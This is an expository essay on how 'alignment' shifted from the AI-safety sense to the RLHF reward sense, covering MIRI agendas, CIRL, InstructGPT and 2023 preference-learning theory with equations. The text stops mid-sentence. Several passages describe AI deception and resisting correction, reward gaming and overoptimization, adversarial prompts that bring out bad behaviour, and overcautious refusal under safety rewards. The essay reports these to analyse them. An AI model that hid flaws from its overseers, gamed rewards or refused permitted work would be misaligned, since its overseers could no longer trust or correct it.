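# How "alignment" changed meaning in machine-learning theory papers

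## What alignment meant in AI safety, and how preference training took the name

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. The term comes from AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could do serious harm. The researchers who introduced it were thinking of systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Since about 2022, the word has also meant a stage in building chatbots. A developer takes a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and trains it further so that its answers score higher on a statistical model of human preferences. Papers in learning theory and optimization, two mathematical branches of machine learning, now mostly use the word in this second sense.

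In the *safety sense*, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, including when it is more capable than its overseers. In the *reward sense*, it means changing a model's outputs to raise expected reward under a model of human preferences, usually while keeping the model close to what it was before preference training. The two senses are connected by a training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Safety researchers helped develop RLHF, and OpenAI brought it to wide notice with InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), presented the method as a way of aligning language models with their users.

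### Definitions from the safety literature

An early, demanding definition came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superhuman AI. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) used "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", to describe a "smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals". They expected trouble because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable system would by default have an incentive to take resources that people were using, deceive its operators and resist correction. They split the task into building an agent that reliably pursues its goals, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent cooperates while its programmers fix their inevitable mistakes.

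Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote of "value alignment". In a 2015 essay for Edge, an online magazine, he observed that being better at making decisions is different from making better decisions. AI researchers had taken the utility function, the numerical statement of how good each outcome is, as given and had worked on maximizing it. A superb maximizer whose sole goal was to produce paper clips would set about converting all the matter it could reach. Russell wanted machines to learn human values from human conduct, and he proposed that the field aim to build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He did not think this would be easy, and wrote that nobody yet knew how much the harm from small errors in the values might grow as machines got better at making decisions.

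Russell and three Berkeley colleagues then put the idea into mathematics. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the value alignment problem as a game between a human and a robot,

$$M=\langle \mathcal S,\{\mathcal A^{H},\mathcal A^{R}\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle .$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of states, $\mathcal A^{H}$ and $\mathcal A^{R}$ are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot, $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state, $P_0$ is a prior over the starting state and the reward parameters, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Both players receive the same reward $R(s,a^{H},a^{R};\theta)$, but only the human observes the reward parameters $\theta\in\Theta$. The robot must act for the human's benefit while still learning what benefits her.

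A toy example in the paper shows what this changes. Let $\theta$, between 0 and 1, be the value of a paperclip and $1-\theta$ the value of a staple. The human makes two items first, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta=0.52$. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, and a robot that began with no view about $\theta$ would infer that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. The mixed batch would have been worth 50. If the human instead makes one paperclip and one staple, she loses 0.04 on her own output, but a robot that interprets her choice correctly makes the mixed batch. Her action is evidence about the reward, and the most informative action is sometimes slightly worse on its own. The formalism assumes that she knows her own reward function, which is a large assumption about people.

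*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a second MIRI agenda, shifted the target of alignment from humanity at large to the people running the system. It asked how, as learning systems grow more intelligent and autonomous, to "ensure that their behavior is aligned with the interests of the operators". In its example, a team asks an advanced system for a plan to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team would welcome a plan to rent computers and search through remedies efficiently, but would be appalled by a plan to multiply robotic laboratories with great damage to the biosphere, though that plan might serve the stated objective just as well.

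By 2018 some alignment researchers were using "aligned" more narrowly, to describe an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants. Under this definition, an AI that misunderstands what its operator wants is still aligned, and its mistake counts as a failure of competence.

The meaning of "alignment" was never completely fixed, even in safety research. In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) date the phrase "AI alignment" to only around 2016 and sort its current uses into three concepts. Early authors disagreed about who should benefit (humanity or the operator) and how much of the problem the word should cover, but they agreed much more closely about what made the problem hard.

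### Five conditions

From these works one can draw five conditions that anything deserving the name in the safety sense would have to meet.

1. What has to be aligned is what the system pursues, and good outputs do not settle that. Taylor and colleagues point out that if a learner represents the fact that its objective contains a defect, it has an incentive to conceal the defect, because its programmers would otherwise change the objective. Such a system would give its overseers the answers they like for as long as they could still correct it.

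2. The target is what people intend, and the signal they give is only evidence of it. Reward a game-playing program by its score, and a good enough learner may exploit a glitch that inflates the score and ignore the game its programmers had in mind. Taylor and colleagues add that greater capability can make this worse, since stronger systems are better at finding loopholes.

3. The system may exceed its overseers. Soares and Fallenstein's definition covers no other kind of system. Taylor and colleagues call a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it works only because the system has failed to discover some fact or to think of some strategy.

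4. Rare, irreversible failures count most. Taylor and colleagues had in mind guarantees that after a certain period a system "makes zero significant mistakes", and they judged prediction methods that are right about 95 percent of the time too weak for the purpose. An article about Russell's research from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, likewise locates the danger in the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimizer more intelligent than the people who chose its objectives.

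5. Success must be verifiable. For Soares and Fallenstein a system that merely seems to work is not enough, even after extensive testing; its developers also need a theoretical account of why their confidence is justified. They cite an evolutionary search program that had to produce an oscillator and instead turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. The program would never have found that trick in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant.

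The wording of the definitions gives the first condition the least support. Taylor and colleagues ask about "behavior", and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a solution to the alignment problem as a policy whose behavior accords with the user's intentions. It seems right to read "behavior" as covering every situation the system might meet, including those in which nobody can switch it off, and on that reading a system with hidden bad aims fails the behavioral test too. But nobody can observe all those situations in advance, so anyone applying the behavioral definition to a very capable system will still need some account of its aims.

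### What learning theorists already meant by the word

Learning theory had no settled meaning of its own to defend against a newcomer. In 2001 Nello Cristianini and colleagues had introduced *kernel-target alignment*, a measure of how well a kernel, which is a function that scores the similarity of two data points, suits a classification task. Take $m$ training points with labels of $+1$ or $-1$ in a vector $y$, and collect the pairwise similarities in a matrix $K$. The alignment is

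$$A(K,y)=\frac{y^{\top}Ky}{m\,\lVert K\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $K$. This is the cosine of the angle between $K$ and the ideal matrix $yy^{\top}$, in which points with the same label are similar and points with different labels are dissimilar. Researchers in machine translation had meanwhile long used "alignment" for the matching of words in a sentence with words in its translation. Neither usage has anything to do with intentions. To a theorist the word suggested a degree of fit between two mathematical objects, and a language model's fit with a reward function sits comfortably next to that.

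Safety researchers had looked to learning theory for help. Taylor and colleagues cite the KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework, in which a learner must either predict accurately or admit ignorance, as a precedent for guarantees of zero mistakes. They also cite Steve Hanneke's disagreement coefficient, which helps bound how many labels a learner must request before it can rule out the wrong hypotheses. They objected that most results of this kind assume either a very simple class of hypotheses or test cases drawn independently from a distribution that the learner can sample during training. In 2016 a theorist could have taken the safety problem as given and tried to weaken these assumptions, but most of the theory papers that now have "alignment" in their titles started from RLHF.

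### How RLHF works

RLHF begins with a pretrained language model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Mathematically, the model is a *policy* that assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers commonly fine-tune it first on example answers written by people; Ouyang and colleagues had about 13,000 prompts for this step. The resulting model serves as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and later training should not move far from it.

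Then people compare responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the approach up to modern deep reinforcement learning. It used comparisons because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. The human judges watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

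From these pairs the developers fit a *reward model*, a neural network $r_\theta(x,y)$ that gives each response a score. (The symbol $\theta$ now stands for the network's parameters.) The bridge from choices to scores is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical assumption from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depend only on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

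Equal rewards give an even chance. A difference of 1 gives the better response about a 73 percent chance, and a difference of 3 about 95 percent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting the model means choosing $\theta$ so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

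$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

with $y_w$ the response that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other one.

Two features of this step matter for later theory. First, predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt has no effect on them. Ouyang and colleagues removed some of this ambiguity by shifting the scores until the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Second, each response has a single score for all labelers, so the model treats disagreement between them as noise around a shared reward. Real labelers fit this assumption only roughly. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10 percent chance that a judge answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one option is plainly better. The labelers for InstructGPT agreed about 73 percent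 of the time, and reward models trained on some labelers' choices predicted the others' choices with 69.6 percent accuracy.

In the last step a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn a high score from the reward model. Leaving aside one optional term, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r_\theta(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

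The *KL divergence*, which is the expected value of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ when $y$ comes from $\pi$, measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the new policy favors responses that the reference policy would rarely have given. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. (This problem has an exact solution, on which much of the later theory rests.)

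The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. Theorists distinguish the *proxy reward*, the learned score that training increases, from the *true reward*, the score they treat as correct. Raising the proxy reward too far can lower the true reward, which is called *overoptimization*. Leike and colleagues reproduce a clear case from earlier work on Atari games, in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's estimated score climbed while its actual game score collapsed. Christiano and colleagues, whose method had no KL penalty, saw a similar failure when they stopped collecting comparisons early. Their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless identical volleys. Their remedy was to keep collecting human judgments throughout training.

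InstructGPT's version also simplified the setting. Leike and colleagues had framed alignment as a problem about an agent that acts over many steps, each with a history and later consequences. In InstructGPT, each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one reward. The objective therefore contains no later consequences for the policy to plan around, and several of the worries behind the five conditions cannot arise in the formalism.

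### How the method took the name

Christiano and colleagues did not call their method alignment, but their introduction raises a concern about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", which they credit to Russell and others. They wrote that communicating our actual objectives to an agent would be a significant step toward addressing this concern. Their results were more modest, though striking for the time. With 700 human comparisons per task, simulated robots learned to move nearly as well as robots trained on the true score, and one learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

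They also described their work as a special case of the cooperative game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had defined, in which the human can only state preferences. In the original game, the robot takes its full uncertainty about $\theta$ into account when it acts. In the 2017 method, the agent maximizes a single estimate of the reward, and the method uses the remaining uncertainty mainly to choose which clips to show the judges next.

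A year later Leike and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, put the method and the word "alignment" in one title. They defined the *agent alignment problem* as the question "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" and proposed reward modeling as a possible answer. Reward modeling means fitting a reward function to a user's feedback and training an agent on it. The proposal assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. Leike and colleagues warned that success was not guaranteed and that the proposal was not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

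Most of the five conditions still appear in their text. They want methods that scale to superhuman agents. Because people cannot judge some tasks unaided, such as a change to an ecosystem whose effects come late, they propose that agents trained on simpler tasks should help people evaluate the next, more capable agent. They leave open whether errors would accumulate along such a chain. They list outcomes so harmful that an agent must learn to avoid them without ever causing them, and they discuss formal verification and theoretical guarantees as grounds for trust. Reward gaming occurs when an agent earns high scores for behavior nobody wanted, and they write that whether one can overcome it in practice is "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They set aside the question of whose preferences should count and consider only one agent with one user.

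In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic brought the word to chatbots. They proposed language assistants as a testbed for alignment research and called an assistant aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) later listed the goal of building a "text-based assistant that is aligned with human values" among several formulas that hardly anyone would reject and that give little practical guidance. But the three adjectives were more usable for a company training a chatbot than anything in the MIRI agendas, because a contractor can read an answer and say whether it seems helpful.

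Ouyang and colleagues completed the term's transfer to preference training the following year. They wrote that large language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text; "in other words, these models are not aligned with their users". They called the next-word prediction objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page differs from following instructions helpfully and safely. They called RLHF an "alignment technique" and the loss of performance it caused on some standard tests an "alignment tax".

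The meaning of "aligned" changes in stages over a short passage of their paper. They remark that the definition has historically been vague and confusing, and adopt Leike and colleagues' aim of models that act in accordance with user intentions. Then, "more practically", they take over the three adjectives from Askell and colleagues. Their main metric for helpfulness is how often labelers prefer one model's output to another's, though they concede that a labeler who reads only the prompt may misjudge what the user wanted. They don't measure honesty directly, because that would require comparing a model's outputs with its beliefs, which they have no way to infer. Instead, they check whether its statements are true. For harm they use narrower stand-ins, such as whether an output denigrates a protected group. Each of these choices is reasonable for an experiment, but together they set aside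 the first condition and replace the target in the second with the signal.

By these measures the training worked well. Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Its output was less toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for respect, no different when the prompt made no such request, and considerably more toxic when the prompt asked for toxicity. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the model's greatest limitation is that it does what the user says.

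Ouyang and colleagues were also unusually frank that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The group included about 40 paid contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the researchers, who wrote the labeling instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. It also included OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts and may want things that their own users do not, such as more time spent on a platform. For most of the project, those customers came off a waitlist whose first members were OpenAI employees, which tilted the group toward the company's own networks. Ouyang and colleagues claimed to have shown that one can align a model to a particular reference group for a particular application, but not that they had chosen the right group. They thought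 it impossible to align one system to everyone's preferences at once.

They were just as direct about the third condition, writing that improving current systems step by step means "not directly facing alignment problems that occur only when aligning superhuman systems". They defended the approach by arguing that it gives researchers real feedback about what works and that several proposals for superhuman systems use RLHF as a building block. They called their models neither fully aligned nor fully safe. These qualifications are all in the paper's prose. A theorist looking for a problem to analyze would more likely have taken the reward-model loss and the KL-penalized objective, which have no terms for these qualifications.

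## The first theory papers after ChatGPT, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By January, Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023) had worked out a statistical theory of the training method behind it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They first use "alignment" in its broad sense, describing the alignment problem as "aligning human values with machine learning systems" and steering learning algorithms toward people's goals and interests. In the next sentence, they introduce RLHF as one of the most promising tools for doing this.

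The meaning narrows a page later, where they introduce the quantity their theorems concern, "the ground-truth reward provided by a human". Until then, a labeler's preferences could be evidence about human values, but this phrase makes the labeler's reward itself the thing to learn, with no separate standard to judge it against. Labelers in this theory still make mistakes, but only random ones, which average out over enough comparisons. If labelers regularly mistook a confident answer for a correct one, the confident answer would count as better under the theory.

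Zhu and colleagues wanted to explain why InstructGPT and ChatGPT worked. Assuming a true value is natural for that purpose, because a statistician needs one to measure an estimate's error.

### Learning the labeler's reward

The paper treats each exchange as a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which a learner sees a context (the prompt), chooses one action (the response), receives a reward and stops. This follows InstructGPT, whose labelers ranked responses to the current prompt alone. The paper later extends its results to decisions over many steps.

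The reward has a simple form,

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle ,$$

where $\phi$ turns a prompt and a response into a list of $d$ numbers, called features, and $\theta$ gives each feature a weight. One obtains $\phi$ by taking a pretrained language model and removing its last layer. Developers of real reward models usually go on training the remaining layers as well. Zhu and colleagues hold them fixed "for simplicity of theoretical analysis", as they admit in a footnote. The true reward has weights $\theta^\star$, and the best policy $\pi^\star$ gives every prompt the response with the highest true reward. They judge a learned policy $\hat\pi$ by its *suboptimality gap*, the true reward it forgoes on average:

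$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\big[r_{\theta^\star}(x,\pi^\star(x))-r_{\theta^\star}(x,\hat\pi(x))\big],$$

with $\rho$ the distribution of prompts.

The learner estimates $\theta^\star$ by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the recorded preferences as in RLHF, a procedure that statisticians call maximum likelihood. With $n$ comparisons, the following bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

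$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^\star\rVert_{\Sigma}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_iz_i^{\top},$$

where $z_i=\phi(x_i,y_i)-\phi(x_i,y_i')$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The proof weighs two quantities against each other. Random choices by the labelers push the estimate away from $\theta^\star$ with a force of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, and the curvature of the likelihood pulls it back, so the estimate cannot settle farther away than the ratio of the two.

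That curvature is part of the constant $C$, which grows exponentially with the largest reward difference the theory allows. When one response is far better than another, labelers nearly always choose it, so their choices carry little information about how much better it is.

The other limitation is that the bound's norm, $\lVert v\rVert_\Sigma=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}$, measures error only along directions in which the compared responses differed. If no pair differed in some feature, its estimated weight can be badly wrong without increasing the measured error. A policy that maximizes the score may well choose a response whose score depends on that feature.

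### A learner that more data does not help

Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen by giving an example small enough to check by hand. The example has one prompt, four possible responses, and true weights $\theta^\star=(-1,\;0.1,\;0.9)$.

| Response | Features | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Response 4 is the best. Of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3. Response 3 is better than response 2 by one point, but under the Bradley–Terry model the labeler still picks response 2 about 27 percent of the time. When that happens, maximum likelihood typically makes the first weight positive, because no other comparison depends on that weight. Responses 1 and 2 then have higher estimated rewards than the other two, so a *greedy* policy, which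 takes the response with the highest estimated reward, picks one of them and loses at least one point compared with response 4.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because it all goes to the pair that has no bearing on the mistake. Even when halved to allow for the chance that the many comparisons mislead too, the expected loss is at least $0.26\times0.5\times1=0.13$. The theorem states that the greedy policy's expected gap is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1, although the written proof argues for the halving only for $n$ above 500. This is an existence result about a dataset built to be lopsided, so it doesn't show how often real preference data are this bad. Zhu and colleagues connect the result to a failure that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed in 2022, when policies trained hard against a learned reward overoptimized it.

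### Pessimism

Their remedy is *pessimism*, an idea from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent has to learn from a fixed set of records and cannot try things out. The learner first forms the set of all weights that are compatible with the data, using the error bound above. It then values each policy at the lowest reward that any weights in the set would give it:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta^{\top}u_\pi-c_n\,\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}u_\pi\rVert_2,\qquad u_\pi=\mathbb E_{x}\big[\phi(x,\pi(x))\big]-v .$$

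The first term is the ordinary estimate. The second is a deduction for uncertainty, in which $c_n$ is the error bound and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The vector $v$ is a baseline, such as the most common feature vector in the data, and it is there because comparisons give information only about differences. (A small correction to $\Sigma$ takes care of features that never vary.)

In the four-response example, responses 1 and 2 depend on a weight that only one comparison measures, so their deductions stay about the same size as $n$ grows. Response 4 appears in no comparison, but its deduction shrinks toward zero because its reward depends only on the second weight, and the $n-1$ comparisons between responses 1 and 2 measure only that weight. Pessimism therefore discounts responses whose features the data cover poorly, whether or not labelers have seen those responses.

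For the pessimistic policy $\hat\pi$, Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}u_{\pi^\star}\rVert_2 .$$

The last factor measures *coverage*, or how well the data represent the responses that the best policy would give. The data need to cover only those responses, because a pessimistic learner almost never overestimates a policy. A lucky score therefore won't lead it to choose a bad response, and it loses only by underestimating the best policy. Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If the coverage factor can be as large as $\Lambda$, then every method has some problem on which its gap is at least of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$.

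They read the result as a rationale for OpenAI's existing practice. The KL penalty in InstructGPT keeps the trained model near its reference policy, and so in the region covered by the reward model's training data. This suggests a link, but the theorem covers a different procedure. The pessimistic algorithm "may not be directly implementable" for a neural network, and for a nonlinear reward their error bound contains a term that stays positive no matter how much data the learner has. They also list the greedy policy as a departure from practice in their conclusion, since developers use the reward to fine-tune an existing model.

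Pessimistic learners have something in common with the learners that Taylor and colleagues wanted in 2016, which would either predict accurately or report that they were uncertain. But a pessimistic learner can represent uncertainty only about the labeler's weights, not about whether the labeler's reward is the right thing to maximize.

### Alignment as an average score

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (April 2023), Wolf, Levine and colleagues first describe harms that chatbots can do, such as misinforming, insulting or manipulating users. They then write that "the act of removing these undesired behaviors is often called *alignment*", and cite seven works for this usage. The first is a 2001 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky on how to design an AI with benevolent goals, and the second is the MIRI agenda by Taylor and colleagues.

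These are odd sources to cite for that sentence. Yudkowsky was writing about the goals of a future AI capable of improving itself, two decades before people were trying to remove bad behavior from chatbots. Taylor and colleagues did write about behavior, but they also described a learner that hides a defect in its objective, and removing visible bad behavior would not fix that defect.

The background citation is a minor issue, since the sentence only describes how people use a term and no theorem depends on it. But it makes the narrower concept seem older than it is, and a student who learned the term from it would expect the older texts to be about toxic output.

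A few pages later the meaning narrows again, this time into a formula. Wolf and colleagues assume that every piece of text has a true score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) on any behavior of interest, which might be honesty, harmlessness or politeness. Call this score $B(s)$. A language model gives each text $s$ a probability, and its alignment with respect to that behavior is the average

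$$B_{\mathbb P}=\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathbb P}\big[B(s)\big].$$

Aligning a model then means raising this number. The definition does not include the model's reasons for producing a text, so a true statement scores the same whether the model makes it to win an overseer's trust or for any other reason.

An average was convenient because Wolf and colleagues wanted to separate the good and bad parts of a model, and averages can be split in this way. Suppose that a model behaves like a mixture, with a bad component of weight $\alpha$ and a good one of weight $1-\alpha$. Its score is then

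$$B_{\mathbb P}=\alpha B_{-}+(1-\alpha)B_{+},$$

where $B_-$ and $B_+$ are the scores of the two components. If the bad component has a weight of 1 percent and a score of −1, and the good one scores +1, the model as a whole scores 0.98. By this measure it is very well aligned.

In their main theorem, Wolf and colleagues prove that if training makes an undesired behavior rare but leaves it with some positive probability, some inputs will bring the model's expected score arbitrarily close to that of its bad component. The theorem requires that the bad component be statistically distinguishable from the good one and stay bad whatever the input. These assumptions about how a language model's probabilities divide into components may hold better for some behaviors than for others. The theorem also shows only that such inputs exist, and ordinary users might never come across them. Wolf and colleagues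 also prove that limiting the length of an interaction can prevent undesired behavior.

The theorem is a good argument against the definition that precedes it, because a model can score 0.98 on average and still fail completely on the input that an adversary chooses. Wolf and colleagues conclude that training which only weakens a behavior is not safe against adversarial prompts. Rare failures had been the main concern of the safety literature, so the result matters for the broad problem even though the definition is narrow.

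### From human values to human preferences

By October the broad opening had shrunk to part of a sentence. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) describes learning from human preferences as a way to "better align" language models "to human desiderata". Before the end of its first paragraph, it frames the problem as a contextual bandit with a fixed dataset, where the goal is to choose the response "most preferred by a human rater" while keeping the policy close to a known reference policy. That goal narrows the meaning of alignment, which was already narrower at the outset than in January.

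They also write that RLHF had succeeded in "solving the problem of aligning generative language models with human preferences", and cite Ouyang and colleagues, who had called their own models neither fully aligned nor fully safe. The remark is unexceptional in the reward sense of alignment, since researchers had a procedure that made models score better with raters, and what remained was to learn how well it worked and why.

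Azar and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, took up those questions because existing theory mostly concerned standard bandit problems and had little to offer on the methods that developers actually ran. One of these was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2023. It starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. For a reward $r$ and penalty coefficient $\beta$, the best policy is

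$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, write the objective for a single prompt in terms of this $\pi^\star$. It becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^\star)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the first is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^\star$.

Rearranging the solution gives a formula for the reward: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. When this is substituted into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only differences in reward, $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons, with no separate reward model.

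To compare the methods, Azar and colleagues defined a family of objectives that contains them both:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\Big[\Psi\big(p^\star(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $p^\star(y\succ y'\mid x)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$, $\mu$ is the policy that produced the responses for comparison, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. The paper's first proposition is that if the Bradley–Terry model is true, choosing the log-odds, $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. This is because the log-odds of a preference under that model equal $r(y)-r(y')$, and averaging over $y'$ leaves $r(y)$ minus a constant.

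Written this way, the standard objective seems strange. The log-odds grow without limit as a preference nears certainty, so raising a response's chance of winning from 99 to 99.9 percent counts more than five times as much as raising it from 50 to 60 percent. If everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$, the implied reward difference is infinite, and the optimal policy drops $y'$ altogether, however large the KL penalty.

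Small datasets make such cases common. Suppose that 80 percent of people prefer $y$ and the data contain three judgments of the pair. About half the time, all three will favor $y$, and DPO will then treat the preference as certain. Azar and colleagues think that RLHF is less affected in practice because its reward models underfit and so never reach the infinite values that the theory requires. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this unintended protection.

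Their own method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), sets $\Psi(q)=q$, so the policy simply maximizes its chance of beating a response from $\mu$. Since a chance cannot exceed 1, the penalty always keeps some force. For a recorded preference of $y_w$ over $y_l$, the loss is

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

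which asks the policy to raise the odds of the preferred response by a set factor and then stop. Take two responses that the reference policy finds equally likely, one of which everybody prefers. DPO moves all the probability to the favorite for every value of $\beta$. IPO gives it 62 percent when $\beta=1$ and 99 percent when $\beta=0.1$.

Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a single minimum, local or global, if $\mu$ and the reference policy can produce the same responses. If $\mu$ never produces some response that the reference policy allows, infinitely many policies minimize the loss, so coverage matters here as it did for Zhu and colleagues. The experiments use only three possible responses and no language model. They confirm that DPO ignores the penalty when one response wins all its comparisons, but they don't show how much this matters at scale.

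IPO assumes less about human psychology than the earlier theory because it doesn't require that people mentally score each response. Its aim is no broader, however. It still maximizes how often people choose a response, and Azar and colleagues offer no other standard by which a popular response could be bad.

### The reference model becomes part of the goal

In December Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback*, announced a theory of "the alignment process of generative models". Their introduction still mentions human values, alongside preferences. In the formal part they assume a ground-truth reward $r^\star$ between 0 and 1 and labelers who follow the Bradley–Terry model. Then they describe the usual order of training and write: "We will then align the LLM on RLHF data". At that sentence "align" has become a verb for the last step of training, after pretraining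 and fine-tuning on instructional data. What the step should achieve is the largest value of

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r^\star(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

This objective resembles InstructGPT's but uses the true reward instead of the learned one. Zhu and colleagues had measured success by true reward alone and treated closeness to the reference policy as a precaution against errors in the estimated reward. Xiong and colleagues made closeness part of the measure of success, so a policy scores lower for moving far from the reference policy even when the learner knows the true reward exactly.

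Xiong and colleagues had practical reasons for not maximizing reward alone. A policy that does so usually gives one fixed response to each prompt, whereas users want variety and faithful text. Maximizing a "safety reward", they note, tends to produce a model that declines to answer at all. Errors in the reward model add to the problem, because models learn to repeat pleasant but useless phrases or invent facts that score well. Xiong and colleagues say their formulation "more accurately reflects real-world alignment practices" than earlier theory did. It does, and the remark shows that by the end of 2023 a theory of alignment could be judged by how accurately it described the way companies train chatbots.

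They prove results for two situations. With a fixed dataset, they add a pessimistic deduction to the objective and bound how far the learned policy can fall short of any other policy $\pi$:

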